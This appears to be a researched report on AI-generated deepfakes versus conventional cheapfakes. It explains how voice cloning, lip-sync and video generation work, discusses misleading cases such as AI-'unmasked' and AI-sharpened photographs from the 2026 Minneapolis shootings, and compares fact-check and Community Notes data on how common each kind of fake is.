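To clone a voice, an encoder network first turns a short recording into a list of numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for two recordings of the same person and different lists for recordings of different people, so the list describes the voice and contains little about the words. A speech generator then uses the list and a text to produce speech in that voice. It often first produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, which another network converts into sound. Some newer systems do not use a separate list. They treat the original recording as the opening of a longer one and continue it with new words.

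A generator can clone a voice from a short sample because it has already trained on the speech of many people. The sample only has to show how the voice differs from others. Rakt (2026), in *Cette nouvelle IA n’a besoin que de 10 secondes*, reports that Eleven v4, a model from ElevenLabs, clones a voice from 10 seconds of audio. Google's Gemini 3.8 speech models need 30 seconds and a consent check, according to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. Cloning does not technically require the consent check, which is a rule of Google's service.

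Ten seconds of calm speech reveal little about how someone laughs or shouts, or which phrases they favour. Eleven v4 lets users type the emotion they want, as Rakt explains, but the model has to base how that emotion sounds on other people's speech. A close relative may notice the difference, but a stranger who has heard the person only on television has less to compare it with.

### Lip-sync and live imitation

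A cloned voice can be combined with real video of the same person if the lips match. Lip-sync models change mainly the mouth region to fit new audio, as Gazis and colleagues describe. In a typical design, software hides the lower half of the face in each frame, and the network fills it in using the rest of the face and a short clip of the audio. Any ordinary video of a person talking can serve as training data, since the original frames show what the hidden mouth should look like. The result may be a genuine interview with invented words. The setting, clothes and gestures are real, so a fact-checker who recognises them may still find the original.

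Face reenactment uses one person's movements to drive another person's face. Gazis and colleagues mention Face2Face, a research system that transferred expressions onto video in real time by fitting a 3D model to the face and re-rendering it realistically. Face2Face dates from 2016, before the word "deepfake" appeared, and used computer graphics rather than a generative network. Real-time reenactment therefore didn't strictly begin with generative AI, but generative models made it far easier to set up.

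Imitating someone on live video at 25 frames a second requires generating each frame within 40 milliseconds. A trained autoencoder can do this on a good graphics processor because it needs only one pass through its networks per frame. A diffusion model that takes 30 passes per frame would need 750 passes a second, although developers have found ways to use far fewer. For live audio, speech-to-speech conversion replaces the speaker's voice but keeps their words and timing, so an impostor can answer questions during the conversation.

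### Video from text

Text-to-video models extend diffusion from a single picture to a whole clip. The main difficulty is keeping the frames consistent. If a program generated each frame separately, a man's jacket might change colour several times a second. Video models therefore process many frames together, so that the prediction for one frame depends on the others. Fifteen seconds of video at 24 frames a second has 360 frames, or about 332 million pixels at 1280 × 720, which is partly why such models work on compressed versions of the video.

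Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November 2026. The model generates and edits clips of up to 15 seconds (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Users can supply reference pictures of a character, a video clip of up to three seconds and audio cues (杨, 2026, *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布*). 杨 also describes clearer lip-sync and faces that stay the same as the camera angle changes, though these read like Google's own claims. Google also offers Veo 3.1, which Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* page calls its leading model for generating video with audio.

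Fifteen seconds is long enough for a fake video, because viewers expect a bystander's video of an explosion to be brief and shaky and to start too late. A faker who needs a longer scene can join several clips, but something may change between them.

### What a fake required in 2018, 2022 and 2026

In early 2018 most people who wanted a deepfake made a face swap. With FakeApp they did not have to write code, but they still had to gather pictures of both people and train the networks on their own computer. *OGAN* (2020), a paper on disrupting face swaps, reported that training still took several days on high-end graphics processors. Verdoliva wrote the same year that realistic manipulation could be very easy with large amounts of data. She also noted newer methods that did not need a huge number of photographs of the person.

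Diffusion models reached the public in 2022. OpenAI offered DALL·E 2 as an online service, and anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it on a good gaming computer. Neither needed source pictures of the scene. Hands and lettering often came out wrong, and users threw away many attempts. Video from text was still limited to research demonstrations, which were silent and a few seconds long.

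By November 2026, the fastest setting of GPT-Image-2.6 could produce a picture in as little as six seconds, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Complex prompts can take up to two minutes, according to the developers' guide. The table compares a face swap with pictures made from text, so the columns aren't exactly equivalent, but each describes what an ordinary user was most likely to attempt.

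| | 2018: face swap | 2022: picture from text | 2026: picture from text, or edited photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source material | Many pictures of two people | None | None, or one photograph |
| Computing | The user's own graphics processor | A gaming computer or an online service | An online service |
| Time | Days of training | Usually under a minute, times many attempts | Six seconds to two minutes |
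| Skill | Collecting pictures, running the training, blending | Wording prompts and picking out failures | Typing a sentence, then corrections |
| Price | Hardware and electricity | About 2 cents a picture | About 2 to 7 cents a picture |

Generating a picture still costs a few cents, as it did in 2022, when OpenAI charged developers 2 cents for a large DALL·E 2 picture. A worked example in OpenAI's current guide uses 823 units of output at $30 per million, or about 2.5 cents. Google charges 6.7 cents for a Nano Banana 2 picture of about 1,000 pixels square. The pictures have improved, and users pay for fewer failed attempts.

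Generating video is quickly getting cheaper. An earlier preview of Gemini Omni Flash costs about 10 cents per second of 720p video, according to Google's price list. 杨 gives a price of 7 cents per second for version 1.2, or about $1.05 for a 15-second clip. Free users can try some of the new features through two other Google products, Flow and Google Vids, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026).

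In 2018, a Google research system could already imitate a stranger's voice from a few seconds of speech, but it took engineers to build and run, and its output sounded less natural than later clones. By 2026, a customer with no training could get a better clone from a commercial website.

Training still takes days of computing, but a company now does it in advance. It trains one general model with far more hardware than any hobbyist had in 2018, and millions of customers share the cost. This arrangement also lets the company refuse requests. OpenAI filters both prompts and finished pictures under its content policy. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines can often avoid such filters, as face-swappers could in 2018, but they also need some of the patience with software that face-swappers needed then.

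### What ordinary editing can't do

Generative models can depict an event that never happened, without starting from an original image or recording. Gazis and colleagues describe text-to-video as extending the threat from tampering with evidence to "event fabrication". Staging or film-studio effects could already do this in principle, but using them to fake something like a burning aircraft carrier was impractical for a post on X. With no original to show next to the fake, fact-checkers have to rely on details in the image or on evidence that the event didn't happen.

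A model generating a picture of an invented event has no information about the real place beyond its training data and whatever the user supplies, so a picture of a particular ship on fire may show the wrong hull number or an impossible arrangement of aircraft. Reference photographs reduce such errors, as does starting from a real picture of the ship and adding only the fire.

Ordinary editing also can't imitate someone live, because it works only on finished recordings. A forger can splice old speeches together to make a politician say a prepared sentence, but can't use the splice to answer questions. A human impressionist can answer them, if one is available who sounds enough like the politician. With voice conversion, an impostor who has a sample of the voice and can improvise answers can imitate even people whom no impressionist has learned to imitate.

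Finally, variants cost almost nothing. One request to OpenAI's interface can return several pictures, and at 2.5 cents each, a thousand versions of a scene would cost about $25. A faker could pick the most convincing one, or post different versions from different accounts so that a search for exact copies finds fewer of them. A faker could also generate the same invented explosion from several angles. Investigators often treat agreement between separate videos as good evidence that an event took place, and models that keep a scene consistent across angles could weaken that test. OpenAI's guide still lists consistency across generations as an occasional problem, so making a set of matching fakes probably takes several attempts.

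When OpenAI put its image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, users created more than 700 million images in the first week, according to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*. By November 2026, OpenAI counted 4 billion a week. Presumably very few of these images were meant to deceive anyone.

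## Cases that fall between cheapfake and deepfake

Paris and Donovan could place every technique on a single spectrum because in 2019 the more advanced methods nearly always took more skill, so fewer people could use them. This was still true of the best deepfakes in spring 2021, when a TikTok account published very realistic videos that appeared to show Tom Cruise. *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (Helmus, 2022) reports that the makers trained their models for two months on many hours of real footage, using two graphics processors that cost upward of $5,795 each, and checked the finished videos frame by frame for giveaways such as unnatural eye movements.

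Editing by typed instruction uses models far more advanced than anything the Cruise team had, but it takes about as much skill as writing a false caption. Some deepfakes still take some work, such as imitating someone live or keeping a long video consistent.

In 2019, CBS News reported that falling prices for graphics processors had led to a rise in "cheap fake" videos, by which it meant low-quality ones. It quoted an unnamed technology executive who attributed their spread to AI. The main example was the slowed-down Pelosi video, which was made without AI, though AI did later contribute to the spread of low-quality fakes.

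### Five questions instead of one line

The skill, time and money needed to make a fake are no longer the only things worth asking about. Other questions are how much of the scene the maker invented, whether an original exists that a fact-checker could find, how many different versions (not just identical copies) the maker can produce, and whether the fake imitates a real person.

| Technique | Skill, time and money | How much is invented | Original to find? | Different versions | Imitates a real person? |
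|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False caption on real footage | One sentence, free | Nothing in the picture | Yes, often online | As many as there are suitable old clips | No, but may misidentify one |
| Video-game footage shown as real | Copying a clip, or playing the game | The whole scene | Yes, in the game | Many | Rarely |
| Pasting or erasing by hand | Minutes if crude, hours if good | One part | Usually | Few, as each takes more work | Sometimes |
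| AI edit of a real photograph | A tap or a sentence | Anything from a patch of background to a face | Yes, but perhaps only on the maker's phone | Many | Sometimes |
| Picture or clip from text | A sentence, from about 2 cents to a dollar | The whole scene | No | Practically unlimited | If the maker wants |
| Voice clone | A sample of 10 to 30 seconds | The words | Only the sample | Practically unlimited | Yes |
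| Human impersonator | A gifted mimic or a lookalike | The whole performance | No | One per performance | Yes |

None of the columns separates techniques that use generative AI from those that don't. Video game footage is as invented as an AI-generated picture, and neither an impersonator's phone call nor a cloned voice has an original. The answers vary most for AI edits of real photographs, which have also caused the most confusion in practice.

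### Sharpened and "unmasked" photographs

On 7 January 2026 a federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in eyewitness videos, so X users asked Grok to "unmask" him. By late that day a picture of a bare-faced man was circulating with the name Steve Grove, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). People then turned their anger on at least two men of that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, neither of whom had any link to the shooting. The picture may not have caused the mistake, since it was unclear where the name came from.

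The camera recorded nothing under the cloth, so the model filled the area with a likely nose, mouth and chin, which may not match any real person's. Farid told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, so a clear result can still be useless for identifying anyone. Gizmodo notes that internet users had already tried something similar with security-camera pictures of the suspect in the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk.

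Lead Stories (2026) traced the unmasked pictures to screenshots of a video, but finding the original shows only that the agent had covered his face. A miscaptioned photograph that circulated the same day was much easier to debunk. Users had shared a portrait of a woman in a green sweater as a picture of Good, and one such post had over 600,000 views, according to PolitiFact. *This isn't a photo of Renee Nicole Good* (Briceño, 2026) traced the portrait to a 2020 Facebook post in which a university's English department had identified the woman as someone else.

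On 24 January federal agents in Minneapolis killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Genuine videos show him holding a phone before agents tackled him, but parts of the footage are blurry, and someone used AI to sharpen a frame. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that many general shapes in the sharpened image matched the video. But the AI left a kneeling agent without a head or hands and merged a leg with a gun on the ground. Some viewers took the object in Pretti's right hand for a gun.

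Any detail that sharpening adds to a picture is invented. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples the number of pixels, so the camera supplied only one in four of them. Ordinary resizing fills in the rest by averaging neighbouring pixels, which leaves the picture blurry. A generative model fills them in with what usually appears in similar images, so a small dark object in someone's hand at a shooting could easily come out looking like a gun.

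Sources describe the Pretti picture differently. Full Fact called it "enhanced". Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, called it both manipulated and AI-generated after finding an invisible watermark from Google's Gemini. Google applies this watermark to pictures that Gemini has edited as well as those it has created, so the watermark doesn't show which happened here. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the picture on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. Goldhamer and Chopra (2026), in *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, report that his office later said staff had not realised it was "slightly edited".

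Each of these descriptions is defensible, since most of the scene happened but a model may have redrawn every pixel. Still, "slightly" is misleading. Officials had said that Pretti approached officers with a handgun, so even a small change to what he appears to be holding could change what the picture seemed to prove.

Duke (2026), in *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand*, tried to distinguish "AI-enhanced" from "AI-generated" video. A Facebook page had posted a clip, labelled "AI enhanced", that showed the gun taken from Pretti going off as an agent carried it away. Duke concluded that the label should have read "AI-generated" because the clip added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks. He took his definitions from an AI video platform's glossary, which is weak support for a general distinction. His side-by-side comparison with the original is better evidence because it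 doesn't rely on the glossary. Duke left open whether the gun had really misfired, but the flash in the clip would not be evidence that it had.

An entirely invented recording can also illustrate a true claim. In June 2025 Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack happened, but forensic analysts judged the video likely to be AI-generated, according to *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

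### Erasers, games, parodies and impersonators

Many phones can now remove an object from a photograph at a tap. Gazis and colleagues give the example of erasing a banner from a news picture. This changes the impression of the event but leaves it recognisable, and they place it between colour correction and face swaps. Soviet retouchers did roughly the same thing by hand when they erased Yezhov. Since 2010 Photoshop has had a tool that fills the gap with patches copied from elsewhere in the picture, while newer erasers generate the missing background. Erasing the banner would therefore produce a cheapfake with the older tool but a deepfake with a newer one, and a viewer might be unable to tell which tool was used. A fact-checker would do better to look for another photograph of the event. The unedited file may exist only on the phone of the person who erased the banner, but somebody else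 at a public demonstration probably took a similar picture.

Video-game footage passed off as real is a cheapfake that resembles a deepfake in most respects. Software drew the entire scene in the clip that people passed off as an attack on the USS Abraham Lincoln in March 2026. A player can film as many versions as they like, from any angle. Clips from the military game Arma 3 have passed for real combat so often that its developer, Bohemia Interactive, published advice in 2022 on how to recognise them. The main difference from an AI-generated clip is that a fact-checker who recognises the game can load it and find the same vehicles and landscape.

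Whether something counts as a deepfake can depend on how it is labelled. In July 2024 Elon Musk reposted a mock campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her. The Associated Press reported that the maker had labelled it a parody but that Musk's post did not. Under a strict definition, which requires a deepfake to be presented as real, the labelled version was not a deepfake, but it became one when Musk shared it without the label, which required no AI.

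People also add false captions to AI-generated clips. In June 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted a video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of Haifa, an Israeli city. The Oversight Board believes the clip was AI-generated and first appeared on TikTok. The post drew more than 700,000 views, even though several commenters said the video was AI. Much of the deception came from the false caption, as with the Forrestal photograph.

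People sometimes call an image a joke only after others object to it. In January 2026 the White House defended an altered image as a meme. David Rand, a misinformation researcher at Cornell, thought the word seemed like an attempt to cast the image as humorous, according to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026). It is hard to establish whether the maker meant the image as a joke, and viewers who believed it were misled either way.

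Paris and Donovan classify human impersonators as cheapfakes, but Helmus explains that the team behind the Cruise deepfakes could not have made them without a talented actor who mimicked Cruise's movements and mannerisms. In other cases, an impersonator is enough without AI. In April 2021, Dutch members of parliament held a video call with a man they took for Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. News reports called him a deepfake. Vovan and Lexus, the Russian pranksters responsible, said they had used only make-up and a lookalike. They are not very reliable witnesses, but the call did not require AI.

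To the people on a video call, a lookalike and a live deepfake are much the same, and in both cases there is no original video to find. The main difference is that a lookalike can imitate perhaps one or two people, far fewer than deepfake software can.

### Whether to keep the two words

These cases give some support to dropping both words and describing each deception instead. The Oversight Board came close to this view in February 2024, although it was discussing Meta's rules rather than vocabulary. A Facebook user had posted a clip of President Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, edited to repeat the moment of contact. Meta's manipulated media policy didn't apply because it covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they hadn't said. The Board argued that Meta should specify the harms it wanted to prevent and treat deepfakes and cheapfakes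 alike, since material altered without AI was common and not necessarily less misleading.

This position is right about the effect on the person shown. In an experiment with 2,085 participants, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake scandal videos substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation whether the technique was "cheap" or "deep". A description is also more accurate than "cheapfake" or "deepfake" for a case like the Pretti frame. But descriptions are less useful for counting fakes or predicting how many will appear, because those tasks require categories.

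Meta accepted the Board's recommendation but kept some of the distinction between AI and other manipulation. Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* lists the recommendation to cover content "regardless of the method of creation" as implemented in full, but the main new label was "Made with AI", which would not have applied to the looped Biden clip. Meta kept a more prominent label for any digitally altered material that carried a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

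Two years later, in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Oversight Board recommended a standard for AI-generated content separate from the one on misinformation, and said that Meta's labelling could not cope with the "scale and velocity" of such content. This was a limited reversal, since the new standard would cover labels, disclosure by users and records of a file's origin, and the Board wanted it separate because much AI-generated content isn't deceptive.

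WITNESS, an organisation that supports the use of video in human rights work, welcomed the decision. The Board had cited WITNESS's analysis of the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, when internet blackouts left gaps in the news that AI-generated media could quickly fill. Old footage with false captions fills such gaps less reliably, because it depends on suitable footage being available.

The other reason to treat generation as distinct is its volume. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied more than 150,000 posts on X and their Community Notes, the corrections that users write and rate. Notes about AI-generated media often surged after companies released new models. This is only a correlation, and a well-publicised release may also make users quicker to suspect AI.

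A tool's reach matters as well as its technology. Grok generated 4.6 million images in 11 days around the start of 2026, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. AI tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, but the campaigner Imran Ahmed told The New York Times (2026) that none had been as widely distributed, as easy to use or built into a large platform.

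"Unlimited" volume can also mislead, because a false post still needs an audience. Fakers can sometimes produce a new version without AI. Agence France-Presse had already identified a near-identical Haifa clip as false, but Meta extends a fact-checker's rating only to identical or nearly identical files. The Board suspected that the text added to the Facebook version was enough to prevent a match, and anyone can add text with an ordinary editing program.

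The claim that no original exists is true of pictures and clips made from text, but not of the Minneapolis pictures, which a generative model also produced. Chrysidis and colleagues sort fakes into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated, with no separate category for a real photograph altered by AI. Their three categories cover 99.8% of the image posts and 97.7% of the video posts. These figures are weak evidence that hard cases are rare, because most labels were assigned with keywords and an AI model, and a model asked to choose a category will usually choose one even when a case is mixed. When the researchers checked 600 posts by hand, people agreed with the labels 87% to 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels are consistent, but little evidence of how many posts mixed real and invented material.

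"Cheapfake" and "deepfake" are therefore worth keeping as names for the tool, as long as nobody uses them to measure skill or harm. "Deepfake" is most useful when a model invented the whole scene, because there is then no original to search for. When a fake was made from a real recording, it helps to say so. "A real video frame in which AI made a phone look like a gun" is a clumsy phrase, but readers learn from it which part to distrust and what to compare it with.

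## Which kind is more common

Nobody has a random sample of false pictures and videos, so every count includes only fakes that somebody noticed. Most counts rely on articles by professional fact-checkers, and one large one relies on Community Notes. In counts that separate the methods, cheapfakes are far more common, mainly because of false captions. Deepfakes were rare before 2023. They now make up about one in seven entries both in European fact-checks and in Community Notes on pictures and videos, although the two figures measure different things.

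### Fact-checks up to 2023

*AMMeBa*, by Dufour and colleagues, draws on 135,838 English-language fact-checks from 166 websites, collected until November 2023. The oldest date from the mid-1990s, but most appeared after 2016, when fact-checkers began to use ClaimReview, a standard tag that lets search engines read their verdicts. In recent years, about 80% of the false claims depended on a picture, video or recording.

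Context manipulation was the most common method among images at every point with enough data. Text-based images came next, and content manipulation, which includes both Photoshop and AI, came last. AI images were a tiny share of content manipulation until early 2023, but then rose so fast that by November they were nearly as common as ordinary pasting and erasing.

The figure of 135,838 describes only the first stage of the work. Raters needed a working link to the original post to classify an image, so they classified far fewer cases in detail, with 32,320 claim-image pairs in one round and 14,282 in another. Platforms often delete misinformation, and Dufour and colleagues suspect that the most harmful posts disappear soonest. They also didn't sort videos by method, although by the end of the study videos featured in more than 60% of the fact-checked claims that involved media. *AMMeBa*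 is therefore strong evidence that cheapfakes dominated still images until late 2023, but it doesn't show whether they also dominated video.

The study probably missed some AI images. Raters recorded an image as AI-generated only if the fact-check said so, and the researchers noticed several images that looked AI-generated in articles that didn't mention it. On the other hand, part of the sudden rise came from fact-checkers' own interest in AI images. In March 2023, many organisations independently debunked a viral AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. Dufour and colleagues measured this repeated coverage with a "Hype Index", the average number of fact-checks per image. For AI images, the index rose sharply in early 2023 and then fell back to about the level of ordinary edits. The researchers counted each image once however many articles covered it, so the duplicates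 didn't inflate the AI share directly. But fact-checkers who were that interested in AI images probably also picked some that they would otherwise have ignored.

### Community Notes on X

CONVEX, the dataset that Chrysidis and colleagues published in April 2026, covers video as well as images and extends more than two years later. The researchers began with 1.8 million Community Notes, written between January 2021 and January 2026, whose writers had marked a post as potentially misleading. They searched the notes for words such as "photo" and "footage", then downloaded the posts, leaving out any that had been deleted or came from accounts suspended by X.

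The researchers sorted the posts by searching each note for phrases such as "photoshopped" or "reused photo", and separately used Gemma 3, a Google model that can interpret images, to classify each post. When the two labels disagreed, they ran Gemma again with the keyword label as a hint and took the majority answer.

| | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 66,135 | 86,131 |
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% |
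| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |
| Cheapfakes in total (miscaptioned or edited) | 83.5% | 84.9% |

Across both columns, cheapfakes outnumber deepfakes by about six to one. Conventional editing is still more common than AI among images, but AI has overtaken it among videos, with roughly 11,000 entries against 8,000. This is not very surprising, since altering a video by hand can mean altering hundreds of frames, while a text-to-video model can generate one from a one-sentence prompt. Cheapfakes therefore outnumber deepfakes among videos only because of miscaptioned clips. Excluding miscaptioned items, AI accounts for 58% of videos and 41% of images.

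In video, AI's lead over editing is less certain than miscaptioning's lead over both. When the researchers checked labels by hand, they disagreed with 9% of the miscaptioned labels on videos. At that rate, 6.8% of all the videos would be wrongly labelled as miscaptioned, which is more than the 3.5-point gap between AI and editing. If most of those videos were actually edited, editing would move back ahead of AI. There is no particular reason to expect this, but some of the labels rest on weak evidence. For 47% of the AI-generated videos, the note doesn't explicitly mention AI, so the label depends heavily on Gemma's judgement.

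Each entry pairs a note with a post, so a post with two notes counts twice. Miscaptioned videos averaged 1.85 notes each, and AI-generated videos averaged 1.61. Dividing each share by the notes per post gives a rough count of posts, which raises AI's share from 13% to about 15% of videos and from 16% to about 17% of images. The correction is too small to change which kind is more common.

Most of the notes are also unconfirmed. X shows a note under a post only after users who usually disagree have rated it helpful, and for about 70% of the posts, raters had not agreed on whether any note was helpful. Some of the "misinformation" in CONVEX may therefore be accurate. Raters reached agreement on 36% of posts with AI-generated videos and just under 30% of those with miscaptioned ones, and they rated more of the notes on AI videos helpful. Restricting the dataset to confirmed cases would probably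 raise AI's share a little.

A more serious problem is that the percentages pool several years in which AI-generated content was becoming more common. CONVEX contains 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. Part of that growth may come from people writing more notes of every kind, but the number of notes on edited material stayed fairly level over the same period. AI-generated video grew fastest towards the end of the period. The pooled figures therefore understate how common deepfakes had become by January 2026, possibly by a lot for video.

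### European fact-checks since 2025

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, publishes a more recent series. Its coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, explained the method in an interview with the EESC, an EU advisory body. Every month EDMO sends its member organisations a questionnaire asking how many fact-checks they published and on what, then adds up the answers. It had 55 member organisations at the time of the interview, covering all EU countries and Norway. Between 31 and 38 usually reply.

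EDMO reported a record for AI-generated disinformation in *AI-Generated Disinformation Hits a New Record in October as Information Integrity Crumbles* (EDMO, 2025). In October, 210 of 1,722 fact-checks concerned fakes made with AI, according to NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025). The share has been higher in most of the later months listed below. The two counts marked "about" are calculated from EDMO's rounded percentages.

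| Month | Organisations | Fact-checks | Concerning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 32 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 38 | 1,605 | about 257 | 16% |
| February 2026 | 32 | 1,253 | about 213 | 17% |
| May 2026 | | | | about 11% |
| June 2026 | 32 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 35 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The number of AI fact-checks was the same in June 2026 as in October 2025. Their share rose from 12% to 15% because fact-checks on everything else fell from 1,512 to 1,151. Similarly, the share rose from December to February while the number of AI fact-checks fell. Other kinds of fake may have become rarer, or fact-checkers may have had less time for them. The total number of fact-checks also varies a lot, for reasons that may have little to do with fakes. EDMO's *Monthly brief no. 54* (2025) counted 1,486 in November, when 32 organisations again replied.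 EDMO (2026) counted more in December, when six more organisations replied, and EDMO's *Rapport mensuel n° 57* (2026) counted far fewer in February.

The differences between December, February, June and September are too small to show a trend. If June's 1,361 fact-checks were a random sample, the margin of error on 15% would be about two percentage points either way, and the real uncertainty is larger because fact-checks cluster around the same events. AI's share clearly rose in late 2025, but these months provide no good evidence that it kept rising in 2026.

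In *What's the harm?*, O'Leary (2026) calls AI content "a fast-growing share of everything fact checkers investigate", which is slightly at odds with EDMO's figures. He works for the British charity Full Fact, and EDMO's figures don't include Britain, so both could be right. The study he introduces, by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people had seen tens of millions of times. It is useful for learning what such fakes are like, but it can't show how large AI's share is because every item involved AI.

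Single events can move the European figure by several points. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes a four-point rise in June mostly to a craze for AI-generated videos of fans in the stands, many of them sexualised. One showed a supporter dressed as Hitler at a Germany match. The share fell again in August and recovered in September. AI-generated fakes that month included a crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb airport and the eruption of an Indonesian volcano, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026). Some of the people who posted them apparently just wanted advertising money.

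Dufour and colleagues found no major event up to late 2023 in which AI-generated media dominated the misinformation. *Israel-Iran War* (EDMO, 2025) describes the war of June 2025 as the first event in which AI-generated content was the leading form of false news. A monthly average can therefore hide short periods in which deepfakes are the main problem.

EDMO counts fact-checking articles, so an AI-generated video of a Ukrainian being dragged off to the front counts ten times if ten organisations debunk it, while a local rumour that one organisation checks counts once. Fakes that cross borders therefore weigh more heavily in EDMO's series, and a picture that needs no translation probably crosses them more easily than an invented quotation. *AMMeBa* avoided this repeated counting by removing duplicates.

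The remaining 85% also includes many fact-checks of claims in words, which aren't cheapfakes, such as the story in June that Haiti's football shirts carried the Polish flag in honour of Polish soldiers. EDMO doesn't publish a separate total for pictures and videos, but *AMMeBa* allows a rough correction. If 80% of European fact-checks concern media, AI's share of those is 15.4 ÷ 0.8, or about 19%. This is fairly close to CONVEX's 16% for images and 13% for videos, given how differently the two sources were compiled. Deepfakes would make up half of the fakes with media only if about 31% of fact-checks involved media, which seems far too low.

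### A worldwide sample

The highest estimate comes from the *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) by ImageWhisperer, an image-checking service. It covers 3,876 claims that fact-checkers around the world, not only in Europe or English-speaking countries, examined between 1 January and 22 July 2026. AI was involved in 1,229 of them, or 32%, which is twice EDMO's share.

According to ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report*, the service sends broad search terms to a Google database of fact-checks that carry the ClaimReview tag, and Google's Gemini model then sorts the results. The sample covers 203 days and contains about 19 claims a day, while EDMO's members in Europe alone publish about 45 fact-checks a day. The sample is therefore a small part of the world's fact-checks, and the search terms might favour some subjects over others. Gemini may also label claims as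 AI-related more readily than a human rater would. The gap between 32% and 15% could reflect a real difference between Europe and the rest of the world, but it is hard to tell because the methods differ so much.

The denominator matters more here than it did for EDMO. The most common type of claim in the sample was fabricated text, so a large part of the other 68% has no picture or video. If 80% of the claims involved media, as in *AMMeBa*, AI's share of those would be 40%, and cheapfakes would still be more common. But it is quite possible that fewer than 63% of the claims (2,458) involved media. The 1,229 AI cases would then be more than half of those, and most of the fakes with media would be deepfakes, assuming that nearly all the AI cases were pictures, videos or recordings rather than text. ImageWhisperer's figures are the best reason to doubt that cheapfakes are still the majority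 everywhere, although they are too rough to disprove it.

### Which kind gets more attention

Counting posts gives the same weight to one that nobody saw as to one that millions saw. To correct for this, Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% of that month's images or videos, then divided each category's share of the viral posts by its share of all posts. A category that made up 10% of posts and 15% of viral posts would score 1.5.

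The average ratio was 1.56 for AI-generated images, 1.02 for edited ones and 0.91 for miscaptioned ones. Multiplying each ratio by that kind's share of all images gives an estimate of its share of the viral images.

| | Share of images | Virality ratio | Estimated share of viral images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 55% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 24% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 25% |

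By this estimate, about a quarter of the viral images were deepfakes, slightly fewer were edited by hand, and over half were real pictures with false captions. For video, the ratios are closer together, at 1.25 for AI, 1.13 for editing and 0.97 for miscaptioning. They give shares of about 16%, 11% and 73%.

The estimated shares for images add up to 104% because the ratios are averages of monthly figures, while the shares pool the whole period. Suppose there were only two months, with equal numbers of posts. In the first, AI made up 10% of the posts and 30% of the viral ones, a ratio of 3. In the second, it made up 30% of both, a ratio of 1. Multiplying the average ratio of 2 by the pooled share of 20% gives 40%, but AI's true share of viral posts was 30%. The calculation overestimates AI's share if the ratio was higher in months when AI made up a smaller share of posts.

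The monthly ratios are also very noisy. CONVEX has roughly 2,000 images a month, so only about 20 can be viral. If AI had no advantage, about three of those 20 would be AI-generated, and two more would push the ratio above 1.5. The average over nearly three years is more reliable than any one month, and AI images were over-represented in most months, so the advantage is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

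Likes account for much of it. To compare the kinds of engagement, the researchers put reposts, replies and likes on a common scale for each month and calculated

E = reposts + replies − 2 × likes

so that a high score means more reposting and arguing than the likes would suggest. Miscaptioned posts consistently had higher median scores than AI-generated ones. People liked the AI pictures and moved on, whereas they argued about the miscaptioned ones and passed them along. AI-generated fakes on X also tend to be more entertaining and more positive in tone than other misleading posts, which fits this pattern. They come more often from smaller accounts too, so their popularity is probably not just a matter of famous people posting them.

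Likes and replies are a poor measure of how many people a fake misleads. Someone may like a picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket because it is funny, and a reply under a miscaptioned war video may come from someone who believes it or from someone pointing out that it is old. By the virality figures, deepfakes get more than their share of attention, but a viral deepfake might still mislead fewer people than a less popular cheapfake.

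### Fakes that nobody counts

A skilful deepfake might never attract a fact-check or a note, which would make deepfakes look rarer than they are. Some indirect evidence supports this. AI-generated videos in CONVEX took a median of 11.3 hours to get their first note, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. The automatic detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested also missed more of the AI images from late 2025 than of those from early 2023. If fakes are getting harder to notice, more of them presumably never get a fact-check or a note.

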